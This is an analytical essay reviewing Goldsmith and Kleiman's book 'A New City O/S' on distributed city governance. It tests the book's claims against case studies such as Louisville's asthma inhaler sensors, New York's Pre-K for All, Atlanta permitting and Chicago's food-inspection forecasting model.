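# A New City O/S: Stephen Goldsmith and Neil Kleiman on Distributed Governance

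## The book and its case against rule-bound city government

*A New City O/S: The Power of Open, Collaborative, and Distributed Governance* is a book by Stephen Goldsmith and Neil Kleiman, published by Brookings Institution Press in 2017. They want American cities to replace a bureaucracy organised around rules with "distributed governance", in which city hall sets standards and shares data as the hub of a network of agencies, residents, contractors and institutions that solve problems together. "O/S" stands for "operating system", their term for the technology, rules, personnel practices and culture that determine how a city government works.

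Goldsmith had managed city governments before he wrote the book as a professor at Harvard Kennedy School. He became known for public-private partnerships and privatisation as mayor of Indianapolis, and later served as New York's deputy mayor for operations. Kleiman, the founding director of the Center for an Urban Future, a New York think tank, taught urban policy at New York University at the time and now teaches at Northeastern University. The book built on two of Goldsmith's earlier ones. In *Governing by Network* (2004), he and William Eggers described governments that deliver services through outside partners as well as their own staff. In *The Responsive City* (2014), he and Susan Crawford argued that good data could let officials use more judgement without weakening democratic control, an idea known as accountable discretion.

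### Discretion and accountability

Discretion is a public employee's authority to choose among courses of action in a particular case. An inspector who finds a loose handrail might write a violation, give a warning or choose to do nothing. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's decisions to a person or body that can question and judge them. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls this person or body a "forum" (a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament). He adds that the official must face possible consequences and argues that without them the official is only providing information. Openness alone does not meet his definition, because no forum has to examine what an agency publishes.

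In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that more discretion makes a city somewhat less accountable because it reduces standardisation. An auditor can quickly check a hundred inspections against one checklist and prove any departure from it. Once inspectors fit their decisions to each building, the results differ for good reasons as well as bad ones, and the auditor has to work out which is which.

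Strict rules have drawbacks too. They make officials predictable even where the predictable act does harm, and Goldsmith and Yang give mandatory arrest policies as an example. Frontline workers (the employees who deal directly with residents or premises) may also become less willing to carry out a policy that leaves them no discretion. Discretion and accountability are still compatible, because an official with wide discretion still owes an explanation, although other people find it harder to check.

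### How the rules came about

American cities adopted strict rules a century ago, for good reason. In the book's opening chapter, which Brookings published as *The Pivot to a New Government Operating System* (2017), Goldsmith and Kleiman begin with the party machines, above all New York's Tammany Hall, which ran on favouritism, nepotism and unaccountable spending. In *Fewer Rules, More Results*, a column from his time as deputy mayor, Goldsmith recalled that front-line employees could lose their jobs when an election went against them.

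The Progressives, an early twentieth-century reform movement of business and citizen groups, responded to each abuse with a rule. Cities began hiring through civil service exams instead of political favours, and defined posts through a system of fixed job classes. They moved procurement to a central office, regulated it heavily and required open bidding. To stop building inspectors from taking bribes, cities put them under a hierarchy of supervisors who enforced uniform practice. The reformers took their idea of good management from the factory, where Henry Ford's assembly line relied on identical steps under close control.

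Goldsmith and Kleiman credit the Progressive model with ending most patronage and with bringing sounder finances, regular rubbish collection and maintained streets. Goldsmith wrote as deputy mayor that New York had "surprisingly little corruption". But he objects, as he did in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Progressive Government is Obsolete* (2011), that rules that once made government more accountable now stifle its employees.

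Part of the explanation is that cities do much more than they used to. Nobody in 1927 expected a mayor to address drug abuse or economic mobility. As their duties grew, cities divided the work among more departments and job titles. A child in public housing may have a teacher, a caseworker and a counsellor who never share what they know. Contractors and nonprofits now also deliver many public services, outside the city's information and personnel systems.

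Goldsmith and Kleiman criticize cities more sharply for measuring compliance, meaning whether employees followed the rules or did the task, rather than outcomes, meaning whether the public's situation improved. The number of buildings inspected is a compliance measure that is easy to collect, but buildings do not all carry the same fire risk, so a department can raise its count without preventing a fire. Goldsmith and Kleiman also wonder whether training and metrics have narrowed police officers' attention to arrests and strained their relations with the neighbourhoods they patrol.

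The old hierarchy also assumed that trained officials knew more than anyone else, and for a long time they did. Now residents carry phones, follow public decisions through open data and, as Goldsmith told StateScoop, a news site on government technology, have "tacit knowledge" of their neighbourhoods that officials lack. A closed chain of command has no good way to take in what residents know.

Not all of these problems come from the rules. Fragmentation comes mostly from growth, and a city could relax every procurement rule it has without getting the teacher and the caseworker to compare notes. The complaint about compliance measures applies most directly to the Progressive model, since a system that defines good work as following rules will naturally measure whether people follow them. Goldsmith and Kleiman object that cities ignore the time and money they spend on monitoring compliance,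 but their opening chapter doesn't estimate that spending either. They offer cases instead, such as Memphis's solid waste division, where nobody knew how many vehicles the fleet had.

### The New York park

Goldsmith and Kleiman's best example is a small one. While he was deputy mayor, Goldsmith had breakfast with a dozen neighbourhood leaders and business owners in an office building across the street from a park. His hosts kept pointing out of the window at the park, which workers had torn up, barricaded and apparently left. Nobody had been able to use it for almost a year.

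Officials later confirmed the story and defended themselves on the grounds that they had chosen the lowest bidder, as the law required. That contractor had only the minimum qualifications and proved incompetent, so the city terminated the contract. The officials then chose the lowest bidder again, with the same result. By the procurement office's standard this was a success, because it had followed the process exactly and nobody had sued, but the place where children should have been playing was still a building site.

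Goldsmith and Kleiman then imagine the same job under their own system. Residents help design the park with interactive online tools. The city mines its records to rate each bidder on the quality and timeliness of past work. During construction, neighbours send in photographs, and evidence of shoddy work stays on the contractor's record for the next bid.

This is a single anecdote about a park he does not name, told by the official whose job was to make such things run. It still shows clearly how a project can fail even when each step is correct. It does not settle how much discretion the solution requires. If the contractors barely met a low standard, the city could raise the standard and keep taking the lowest bid, which would improve the rule without adding room for judgement. Rating bidders on past performance requires more judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as good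 work and how much a late finish should weigh against a low price.

### Louisville's inhalers and "project innovation"

Goldsmith and Kleiman argue that the old system performs badly and that most celebrated urban innovations happen outside it. They use the term "project innovation" for a successful new programme that leaves the larger system of government unchanged. Their main example comes from Louisville, Kentucky.

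Ted Smith became Louisville's innovation director in 2011 and looked for lists on which the city ranked worst. Air quality was an obvious candidate because the city lies in the Ohio River Valley, which traps pollution, and its asthma rates were high. Goldsmith and Kleiman write that the health department had other priorities, such as opioids. So Smith called David Van Sickle, a former researcher at the Centers for Disease Control, whose company, Propeller Health, made a small inhaler sensor that reported each puff an asthma patient took.

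Goldsmith and Kleiman describe the sensors as tiny GPS devices, but the sensors worked a little differently, which matters for the results. Su, Barrett and colleagues (2016) explain in *Feasibility of Deploying Inhaler Sensors to Identify the Impacts of Environmental Triggers* that the sensor logged the time of each use and sent it by Bluetooth to the patient's smartphone, which supplied the location. Patients without a smartphone got a hub that could not record their location.

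Local philanthropies paid for the pilot, which involved 300 devices over 18 months, according to *Air Louisville Program Update* (Smith and Combs, 2017). A grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, then paid for an expansion that enrolled 1,147 residents. Goldsmith and Kleiman write that the team could now pinpoint where and when pollution was worst, and that it found some of the heaviest asthma burdens a few miles downwind of the factories, though most people had suspected the areas next to them. Smith similarly told PBS NewsHour that the early clusters in the pilot were not where people had generally expected them.

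The published pilot data are more limited than that account suggests. Su and colleagues analysed 5,660 inhaler uses by 140 volunteers between June 2012 and February 2014. Only 23 percent of those uses had a location, so the hotspot map is based on roughly 1,300 events. Inhaler use rose with particulate pollution and weed pollen and was lower where there was more tree cover. It was also higher around churches, schools and government buildings, probably more because people spend their days there than because of the air. Nesbitt, Barrett and colleagues (2014), in *Technology-driven asthma data can support surveillance efforts*, also warned that clustered participation could make the hotspots unrepresentative.

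The larger study gave the city firmer evidence for planning, including a map of asthma risk by census tract. The estimated gains were modest. Smith and Combs calculated that extending tree canopy from 31 to 40 percent of the region would reduce inhaler use by less than 1 percent, or by 2 percent if the planting concentrated on high-risk areas. Cutting traffic-related pollution by 20 percent across the region, and by half in those high-risk areas, would reduce inhaler use by 5 percent.

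Patients seem to have done much better than that. Xconomy's *Research Shows How Inhaler Data Help Patients Breathe, Cities Plan* reports a 78 percent fall in inhaler use after 12 months. That figure covers only people who shared data for at least a year, so it leaves out those who gave up. Most participants also had poorly controlled asthma when they enrolled, and people who join a programme at a bad time tend to improve somewhat anyway.

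For Goldsmith and Kleiman, though, the main lesson is administrative. The health department was a "bystander", and Smith created a separate nonprofit, the Institute for Healthy Air, Water and Soil, to house the project. He ran it for about two years while holding his city job. Goldsmith and Kleiman hear such stories constantly. One local official told them that an innovative project is doomed as soon as it reaches human resources or the budget office. They cite the economist Anthony Downs, who held that bureaucrats cling to rules because they are punished for errors. Clever officials therefore work around the agencies, which don't change.

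"Bystander" is too strong a word. LaQuandra Nesbitt, the director of Louisville's health department, presented the pilot's results at a public health conference in November 2014. PR Newswire's *Louisville To Use Technology and Innovation to Reduce Burden of Asthma* (2015) lists the department among the participants in the expansion, and dates the nonprofit to March 2014, just after the pilot's data collection ended. Other agencies joined later. The OECD's *AIR Louisville* records that traffic engineers re-timed lights to ease congestion and that the city's sustainability staff worked to plant more trees.

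So the project was less separate from the city than Goldsmith and Kleiman suggest. The label still fits reasonably well, since grants funded the work and the project ended in 2017. But the obstacle in their own account is a department with other priorities. No exam, job class or bidding rule blocked Smith, and a department free to act as it chose could still have turned him down.

### What the rules still protect

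Goldsmith and Kleiman grant that corruption, patronage and waste "still lurk". What, then, does a city lose when it loosens the rules?

As deputy mayor, Goldsmith objected that promotion exams in the New York fire department kept the commissioner from promoting the battalion commander who had performed best. But the exams also keep a commissioner from promoting a friend, and they give a rejected candidate a score to point to. The lowest-bid rule offers similar protection, because a losing bidder can compare prices to show that the city cheated. Competence is a matter of judgement, so a bribed official could simply claim that the chosen firm was more competent.

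Another of his examples counts more directly against his argument. Mayor Michael Bloomberg withdrew free parking permits from thousands of city employees after widespread abuse, and an arbitrator overruled him. Goldsmith called this a dismantling of accountability, meaning the mayor's accountability to voters. But an arbitrator who can question and reverse a mayor's decision is a forum in Bovens's sense, so some of what looks like red tape to a deputy mayor is accountability to someone other than voters.

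Goldsmith and Kleiman argue that cities no longer have to forbid employees from using their own judgment, because they can now monitor how employees use it. GPS tells managers where field employees are and how long a job takes. Photographs from workers and residents show whether the job was finished properly. Software can search field notes for signs of bias and identify inspectors who write far too many or far too few violations. In *Digital Transformation* (2014), a report for the Manhattan Institute, Goldsmith had already argued that employees who solve problems should get more discretion and be more accountable for how they use it.

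These tools catch some abuses much better than others. GPS will catch an inspector who never turns up. But one who turns up, stays the usual time and takes cash to overlook a blocked exit looks ordinary in the data, and in a department where most inspectors take cash, the honest one is the outlier. The tools also supply only the information needed for accountability. Somebody still has to ask the questions, reach a judgement and impose a consequence. Goldsmith and Kleiman do want employees "better disciplined" where necessary, but managers have to do that themselves.

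Researchers have tested the worry about favouritism by studying procurement, mostly in Italy. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2017) examines a reform that gave officials more say over municipal works contracts. After the reform, more of the contracts went to politically connected firms, and the winners were less productive. These effects were concentrated in towns with more corruption and less competent politicians and officials.

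Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo report more encouraging findings in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*. They compared Italian public works contracts above and below a value threshold. Below it, officials could more easily choose whom to invite to bid. With that discretion, the same firms won more often, which can reflect either favoritism or a record of finishing the job, but the results were no worse and may have been better.

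Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, help distinguish the two. Using data on Italian firms and officials under investigation for corruption, they found that negotiated awards were linked to corruption only when competition was restricted. Because the study concerns Italian building contracts, it offers little evidence about a frontline worker alone with a business owner, as in an American restaurant inspection. But for a case like the New York park, it suggests that the city could weigh each contractor's record, as Goldsmith and Kleiman want, as long as it kept letting every qualified firm bid.

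## How distributed governance is meant to work, and how reviewers received it

Goldsmith and Kleiman want to replace the whole system in which contractors, inspectors and budget offices work. They compare the new system to the software on a phone. Choosing contractors on their record would be only a small part of the change.

### The city as a platform

A phone's operating system runs the basic functions and supports apps from the phone's maker and outside companies. Users notice it only when it fails. Goldsmith and Kleiman want city hall to do a similar job, supplying data and rules on which other organisations would build services. In their analogy, a city's laws and structures are its "internal code", which it has to rewrite as well as buying sensors and cloud software.

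Goldsmith and Kleiman borrow the phrase "government as a platform" from Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. In *Government as a Platform* (2011), O'Reilly argued that government should provide basic infrastructure that others can build on, instead of delivering every service itself. GPS is one of his examples. The US military built the satellites, and once the government opened the signal to civilians, private firms made navigation products that no agency had planned.

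Goldsmith's platform is more tightly run than GPS, which anyone can use without permission. In the Harvard Kennedy School interview *Stephen Goldsmith explains how technology is about to radically transform how city governments operate* (2018), he described a network that the city manages "pretty carefully". With taxis, for instance, the city might control prices, access and routes while other organisations run the cars and the software.

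Goldsmith and Kleiman divide the change into six "pivots". Three concern city hall. Employees would look for ways to work with other agencies instead of keeping to the duties set by their own agency's rules. Managers would judge work by its impact rather than by compliance. Employees, who now mostly carry out orders from above, would also get data and the discretion to make decisions.

The other three concern how city hall deals with everyone else. It would stop monopolising information and answers and give others a platform to contribute solutions. It would organise services around residents' convenience rather than its own. Finally, it would combine the work of many outside organisations instead of acting as the main producer of public services.

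City hall would still set the rules for conduct, quality, equity and privacy, and would remain responsible for data security. Partners would have considerable autonomy in delivering the service, and who owned the buildings or vehicles would matter less. Goldsmith and Kleiman accept that "legitimacy and authority will often be mashed up across partners".

Distributed governance complicates accountability. A parent knows who to blame if a city school runs a bad class. But if a church group runs it to the education department's standards, in a building the fire department approved, each of the three can blame the others. A contract can settle who answers for what, but contracts that try to settle everything get long.

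The new system has three building blocks. Two, user experience and acting in time, describe how services should work for their users. The third, the "socio-technical ecosystem", consists of shared data and analytic tools, plus the working relationships and administrative rules people need in order to use them.

### User experience

"User experience", or UX, is the software industry's term for how easy and pleasant a product is to use. Goldsmith and Kleiman complain that city departments have largely designed their systems for their own convenience. Data-Smart City Solutions' *UX* (2018), a chapter summary from Goldsmith's programme at Harvard, recommends that cities begin with the user, before the agency decides how to administer a policy. It also advises offering several channels, including text messages and personal contact, because a website and a telephone helpline won't reach everyone.

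City employees are users too. Goldsmith told Harvard Kennedy School that he had been "quite guilty" of giving staff new technology without checking with them whether it slowed their work. He had recently watched his doctor type through an annual check-up and complain about the records software.

One of the book's examples of better service is the Indiana Bureau of Motor Vehicles, a state agency. According to Meeting of the Minds' *A Book Review of A New City O/S*, the bureau's "Customer Choices" programme let people use partner dealerships or the internet, book appointments and check waiting times, and customer satisfaction improved dramatically. Dealers would charge a fee, but people could avoid it by going to one of the state's 142 branches, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Car dealers to offer license plates*.

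Some of the improvement probably came from ordinary management of those branches. Government Technology reported that the average visit to the Vincennes branch fell from 17 minutes in June 2006 to 10 minutes in June 2007. The state announced its dealership pilot around the end of that period, so dealers could hardly have taken over much of the work by then. Vincennes was only one branch, however, and it had moved to new premises. The Indiana Bureau of Motor Vehicles still measures visit times, and it put the statewide average for 2025 at 15 minutes 30 seconds, across more than 6.3 million transactions.

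### Acting in time

"Acting in time" begins with predicting problems. Goldsmith and Kleiman mention sensors that alert Minneapolis when a bridge needs attention, and water pipes in South Bend that signal a change in pressure. Goldsmith concedes that prediction is relatively complicated and expensive, and says cities should choose their most important targets for it.

Cities can also work on several steps of a request at once. Suppose a building permit needs approval from zoning, fire and tree officials, each of whom takes a week. The applicant waits three weeks if the file passes from one official to the next, but only one week if all three receive it on the same day, even though none of them works any faster.

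To find such delays, a city has to measure elapsed time, which Data-Smart City Solutions' *Government That Acts in Time* (2018) recommends including in every productivity report. An official who spends twenty minutes on each application looks efficient even if the applications first sit in a pile for a month. The city will record that month only if it starts timing when the applicant applies.

Atlanta needed such a clock. A 2005 study described in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that permits that took as little as four weeks in neighbouring cities could take up to 40 in Atlanta. The city later replaced its single process for all permits with separate streams, each with its own time standards, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *The Department of City Planning Highlights New Permitting Standards* (2017). Under the old process, even a fence permit often meant several days of visiting one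 office after another. WABE's *Atlanta To Expand New 'Express' Building Permit Process* reports that by the second month, applicants for minor projects were getting through in 42 minutes on average.

That is a large improvement for people building fences, but it is weak evidence about the large projects that had presumably waited longest. Meeting of the Minds repeats the book's figure that customer satisfaction doubled. The consultancy that had advised Atlanta on the reform also ran a survey that found satisfaction rising, so it was partly evaluating its own work. A permit office must also check that plans are safe. It could cut waiting times and please applicants by checking less carefully, which could lead to structural failures.

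The reform was also incomplete. In March 2023 the city began another round of streamlining, with a single online portal and a central point of contact, according to a notice that the Piedmont Heights Alliance (2023) reposted. That month the City of Atlanta Office of the Inspector General began investigating a complaint that a permit technician had asked a customer for money to have an application reviewed. Long queues make such offers tempting, which is a good reason to shorten them.

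### Reg✓ and the applicant with no record

Goldsmith and Kleiman's most specific proposal for regulation is Reg✓, a fast track for permits modelled on TSA PreCheck, the American programme that gives vetted airline passengers a quicker security check. The city would look at each applicant's history and the complexity of the request, and speed up simple requests from people with good records. A restaurant owner who had opened three safe restaurants would get the fourth approved sooner, and inspectors could spend more time on riskier cases.

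But somebody opening a first restaurant has no record. Whether Reg✓ hurts that person depends on how it saves time. If an office has one reviewer who needs a day for each application, moving ten trusted applicants to the front of the queue may make a newcomer wait up to ten days longer. If their records also let the reviewer finish each of their applications in an hour, the queue shrinks and most newcomers get their permits sooner too.

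Even then, the established owner opens first, which matters when two restaurants compete on the same street. The chapter summary warns that strong interest groups can use regulation to create barriers to entry. Reg✓ could become a mild barrier of this kind because it gives an advantage to owners who have already been in business.

Cities could reduce the problem fairly easily. Atlanta's express permits depended on the size of the project, so a first-time applicant could use them. Travellers who rarely fly can still join PreCheck by passing a background check, and a city could similarly let new owners qualify through training or an early inspection. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Streamlined Permitting & Licensing* recommends an ombudsman to guide small businesses through the process. An ombudsman would help newcomers with the paperwork but would not by itself get them onto the fast track.

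### Pre-K for All

The book opens with New York's Pre-K for All, which offered a free full-day place to every four-year-old whose family registered. Mayor Bill de Blasio announced in April 2014 that the city had the money. By September more than 50,000 children had started.

City hall set the health and safety requirements and decided how providers would assess children. It also created a simple application process for parents and published information about each programme's quality. Public schools did the teaching, along with some 500 community organisations and other providers, including nursery schools, daycare centres and religious groups. Many of these were small, and officials helped them with fire-safety and health forms instead of rejecting incomplete ones. Goldsmith and Kleiman quote a former education official who was amazed to hear the fire chief announce at a press conference,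 "Pre-K for All is my responsibility!"

City analysts also combined databases to find households likely to include a four-year-old, and outreach teams contacted them much as a political campaign contacts voters. Before one weekend of canvassing, a young staff member stayed up late using Google Maps to make a walking route for everybody. This account comes from the Berkman Center's *On the Road to "Pre-K for All"* (2015), a Harvard study whose lead author, Susan Crawford, had written *The Responsive City* with Goldsmith.

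Goldsmith and Kleiman overstate the case when they write that "nearly complete data sharing" drove the system, since they also say that much of the information was scattered among departments, schools and community organisations. The Berkman Center found that the city gave priority to the software its outreach teams needed and revised its other systems as it went along. That was sensible, because waiting for a perfect system would probably have meant missing the first day of school, but the city launched the programme without the integrated data that the book's model calls for.

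The programme also built on existing pre-K provision and earlier planning. Potter (2015), in *Lessons from New York City's Universal Pre-K Expansion*, notes that 19,483 children were already in full-day pre-K in 2013 and another 39,045 in part-day programmes. De Blasio had campaigned on the expansion and published a plan in January 2014. The Berkman Center counts 53,250 children in full-day places that September. The increase of about 34,000 was still remarkable for one summer, though the city had planned to get some of the added places by lengthening half-day programmes.

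Goldsmith and Kleiman report that 92 percent of surveyed families rated their children's pre-K programme excellent or good. The figure comes from a survey of 1,100 parents that the city commissioned, in which 63 percent chose "excellent" and 29 percent "good", according to Chalkbeat's *Parents say pre-K is helping their kids, and saving them money too* (2016). Parents were likely to rate the programme generously because it had just spared them a large childcare bill.

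Classroom observations are more independent evidence. Education Week (2017) reported average scores from more than 1,000 of the city's programmes in 2015–16. On a seven-point scale, they scored 6.2 for emotional support, 6.1 for classroom organisation and only 3.3 for instructional support. All three scores beat the average for a sample of Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor children. Quality therefore seems to have held up during the rapid growth, though teaching was the weakest area.

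It is unclear how much of this was due to distributed governance. The Berkman Center concluded that the launch would probably have failed without de Blasio's frequent involvement. The launch was also well funded. The state gave the city $300 million for the first year, and the city's plan allowed $10,239 per child, 42 percent more than it had been spending.

New York's earlier attempt at universal pre-K, which also involved outside partners, offers a rough comparison. A 1997 state law set out to provide pre-K for every four-year-old by 2002 and required school districts to spend at least a tenth of their grants on work with community organisations. By the target year only a quarter of the state's four-year-olds had places, mainly because the money fell short, though some districts were also slow to start.

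Money alone would probably not have been enough in 2014 either. Goldsmith told Harvard Kennedy School that a programme run entirely inside government would not have had enough classrooms or teachers, and Potter records a dramatic increase in places at community organisations. So the partners supplied much of the space, while the mayor made the agencies cooperate. But the case can't show that agencies would cooperate like this on an ordinary service that the mayor isn't watching, and no mayor can watch more than a few. The programme has lasted, and Education Week (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani now wants free care for all children under five.

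### The charter school dispute

Goldsmith and Kleiman briefly mention a complaint about charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the school district. Critics accused the city of demanding so much procedural detail from "out-of-favor" charter providers that they could not take part. The dispute deserves more space than the book gives it, because it concerned how much freedom the hub leaves its partners.

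In 2015 Success Academy, a large charter network, opened pre-K classes for 72 children, whom it chose by lottery from about 4,700. The city sent it a 241-page contract for each of its three sites. Judge Garcia, writing for the state's highest court in *Matter of DeVera v Elia* (2018), listed some of the terms. They limited children to three field trips a year and 30 minutes of screen time a week, and required at least two hours and seven minutes of playtime. The city could also change the curriculum requirements at any time. When Success Academy refused to sign, the city would not pay.

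The state education commissioner sided with the city. She found that the contract gave the city a way to oversee the use of public money, and that no other provider had refused to follow its rules (WNYC, *State Rules Against Success Charter in Pre-K Fight*, 2016). A lower court dismissed Success Academy's challenge, but an appeals court reversed that decision. In November 2018 the state's highest court agreed with the appeals court by five votes to two (Rose, *Charter schools in Queens allowed to monitor their own pre-K*, 2018). It held that state law gave oversight of charter pre-K to the bodies that license charter schools, so the city could not set the curriculum.

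The court did not decide whether the city's rules were good. Somebody has to keep four-year-olds from spending the day in front of a screen, and limiting screen time is a reasonable way to do it. But a playtime minimum of two hours and seven minutes is the sort of rule Goldsmith and Kleiman object to elsewhere. Their model requires city hall to set standards without dictating procedure, and they don't say how to tell a standard from a procedure.

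### Do better services rebuild trust?

Goldsmith and Kleiman expect a "virtuous circle" in which better services increase trust in government. According to the summary of their UX chapter, every contact with government can build or erode trust. This is plausible for a single contact. Someone who gets a permit in 42 minutes will probably think better of the permit office than someone who waits a week.

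It is less certain that trust in the permit office would extend to government in general, and the book's own figures give some reason to doubt it. Goldsmith and Kleiman cite the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, which found that Americans' trust in government fell to 37 percent after the 2016 presidential election. City services can't have changed much in a few months, so national politics is the likelier cause. They also note that Americans consistently trust local government more than the federal government, which means that cities are trying to restore trust that was mostly lost elsewhere.

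Satisfaction surveys can't show whether better services increase residents' trust in the city. The parents who praised their pre-K programmes were rating those programmes, and some may have given high marks because they already trusted the city. A proper test would measure residents' trust before and after a service improved, and compare the change with that among residents whose service stayed the same.

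Who benefits also matters. Goldsmith and Kleiman worry about a trust gap between well-educated, high-income Americans and everyone else. A free preschool place might help close that gap, while a fast track for established businesses might widen it. To their credit, they warn readers not to assume that "a few notable reforms" will win back trust, though this makes the promised circle much slower to start.

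### Endorsements and reviews

Brookings advertised Goldsmith and Kleiman's book with praise from four people. Mitch Landrieu, then mayor of New Orleans, called it "a bold rethinking", and Eric Garcetti, then mayor of Los Angeles, called it a blueprint. Donald Kettl, a professor of public policy, found it "genuinely fresh and innovative". Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments use technology, said it would help "any change agent". These comments come from friendly readers. The opening chapter praises projects in both mayors' cities, and Kettl had worked with Goldsmith on a book in 2009.

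Publicity for Goldsmith and Kleiman's book also quotes two published reviews. *CHOICE*, a magazine for academic librarians, rated it "Highly Recommended". William Eimicke wrote in the journal *Public Administration Review* that it would be very valuable to senior managers in state and local agencies.

News coverage was slightly less favorable. StateScoop called the book's forecast "rose-tinted" without supporting the criticism, then let Goldsmith explain his ideas. He told the site that he and Kleiman had written with "an inherent optimism" about local officials and technology.

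Meeting of the Minds, which covers urban innovation, was also sympathetic but raised practical doubts. The book calls for leaders who can inspire people, oversee detail and recruit excellent teams, but many leaders divide their time between politics and crises. Many cities struggle to find even small sums for new projects, hire talented people and buy basic goods. For them, the review says, the whole transformation "can seem like a pipe dream". These doubts are serious because Goldsmith and Kleiman want to reform hiring and procurement, among other things, and a city that hires badly must still recruit the people who will fix its hiring.

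Goldsmith has a partial answer on money. Cities can now rent software and pay by the user, so a medium-sized city no longer faces a huge bill at the start. He expects large savings in time but admits they "aren't on day one, but the costs are". The review suggests starting small. Cleaner data would make it easier for outside organisations to help with analysis, which would free staff for other improvements. This plan is probably more realistic, although it looks a lot like the piecemeal innovation Goldsmith and Kleiman want cities to get beyond.

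Scholars have objected more fundamentally to describing a city as a computer. In a review of Shannon Mattern's *A City Is Not a Computer* (2021), Galvan summarises Mattern's case that technology can add to the intelligence of people and communities but can't replace it. Dashboards, for example, tend to display whatever is easiest to measure. Mattern also criticises Alphabet, Google's parent company, for treating its failed Sidewalk Toronto development as an engineering problem rather than a philosophical one.

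Goldsmith and Kleiman escape some of this. They say their system is "not a technology fix", and they value what residents know about their own streets. But the comparison with a phone still misleads in one respect, because the company that owns a phone's operating system can rewrite it, while a city's "code" belongs partly to the state legislature, the courts and the unions. New York found this when it tried to set the length of playtime at a charter school.

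## Data, analytics and the city employee

The third building block, the socio-technical ecosystem, concerns how information reaches city employees and what they can do with it. Goldsmith and Kleiman argue that this ecosystem distinguishes distributed governance from a loose, ad hoc network. Data come in from agencies, sensors, contractors and residents, including residents' social media posts. Analysts combine the data and look for patterns, and the result goes to someone with the authority to act on it.

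Joining the data is hard because departments may identify the same building in different ways. A fire department may file it under its address, while the tax office uses a parcel number. Until somebody matches the two, nobody can see that a building with three fire complaints also has an owner who has stopped paying taxes.

The last step, letting employees act on the data, is easy to neglect. Goldsmith and Kleiman admire Caterpillar, the heavy equipment maker, whose sensors and analysts let operators repair machines before they break. This works because the operators can take a machine out of service. A city inspector who gets an equally good warning but needs three signatures to act on it will arrive late.

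### What city hall would have to change

Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Problem-Solving Public Servant* (2018), a summary of the book's chapter on employees, lists the administrative changes. The mayor would commit to the new system and appoint a chief with authority across agencies to carry it out. A central data analytics team and a project management office would support the departments. The city would reform hiring to attract better candidates and set up academies to train its staff. According to Meeting of the Minds, San Francisco and Denver already run courses in process improvement, data analysis and new technology.

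The chief needs that authority because a department often has little to gain from sharing its records. Its staff have to clean up the records first, and outsiders may then use them to find the department's mistakes. This part of the system is top-down and probably has to be, although the summary warns readers not to mistake the system for a top-down one. Frontline workers would get more discretion, but senior managers would use far more data to see which workers excel and which need training or a different job.

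The summary also tells cities to "embrace labor", on the theory that unions will cooperate once both sides see a benefit. The book's example is the solid waste division in Memphis, which had 454 staff and a $58 million budget. The division did not know how many vehicles it had or what its staff cost. Its operating expenses were far above private-sector benchmarks, and the retirement system was so weak that ailing older workers stayed on the payroll. Skip Stitt, a consultant who advised the city, told Goldsmith and Kleiman that the union and the managers distrusted each other because only a few people had access to information. While they fought, both overlooked outdated routes and bad repair practices that hurt everyone.

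Memphis then adopted gain-sharing, which rewards employees for ideas that save the city money. A driver who knows that a route doubles back has little reason to tell a manager if the only result is more work, but might do so for a share of the savings. To calculate the savings, a city needs good data on what the work used to cost. It should also track missed collections, or employees could earn a bonus by providing worse service.

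Goldsmith and Kleiman call the Memphis reforms successful, but their opening chapter gives no figure for the savings, and neither does Meeting of the Minds. The case is a good reason to try gain-sharing, but without a comparison of costs before and after, it is poor evidence of how much gain-sharing saves.

### Food inspections in Chicago

Goldsmith and Kleiman write that Chicago's food inspectors changed their schedules by mining social media. This description best fits FoodBorne Chicago, a project that began in 2013. It looked for tweets about food poisoning and helped the people who wrote them file complaints. The City of Chicago (2015) counted 150 additional inspections in the project's first year.

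In a larger project, which did not use social media, Chicago built a statistical model to predict which of its more than 15,000 food establishments would have a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. The city has only about three dozen inspectors, and with the model they could visit those establishments first.

The city tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, which inspectors had carried out in their normal order. They found critical violations at 258 establishments, 55 percent of them in the first half of the period. If they had followed the model's order, they would have found 69 percent in that half, and would have found violations about seven and a half days sooner on average, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*.

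Later research was more critical of the model. In *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) found that the most influential variable was the inspector. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups. The strictest group cited critical violations in 40.6 percent of inspections and the most lenient in 2.4 percent. A restaurant could therefore go to the top of the inspection list because its last inspector was strict, even if it had passed that inspection.

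*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) showed that the strictest inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city, so the model scheduled inspections there earlier. In two other areas, violations came to light at least ten days later than the city average. Singh and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy: give inspectors their usual share of the work and let the model reorder only the visits within it. This removed most of the unfairness but gave up some of the speed.

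It is also unclear whether the model helped once the city started using it in 2015. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if routine inspections caught problems earlier, inspectors responding to complaints should find no more violations than before, but those inspectors found more. City staff thought this could reflect changes they had made after feedback from the state health department. The seven-day gain comes from a simulation, and the results since then don't show whether the city achieved it.

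### Smoke alarms in New Orleans

New Orleans used data to decide where to offer free smoke alarms. Building fires killed 22 people there between 2010 and 2014, according to StateTech's *The New Orleans Fire Department Calls on Data to Save Lives* (2018). In November 2014 a single fire killed five people, three of them children.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Orleans Uses Census Data to Hand Out Free Smoke Alarms* (2019) explains that the city combined census surveys with its own records. It used them to estimate where homes were least likely to have an alarm and where fires were most likely to kill. The city then averaged the two scores for each census block group, a small cluster of city blocks, according to its *Analytics-Informed Smoke Alarm Outreach Program*. The model ranked only areas, so firefighters still had to knock on every door, although Goldsmith and Kleiman write that the data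 identified the dwellings most at risk.

Richard Todd, who worked for the city at the time, told StateTech that they found homes in need of alarms at twice the rate of random visits. The city had distributed more than 10,000 alarms by September 2016, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2016), and about 18,000 by 2018.

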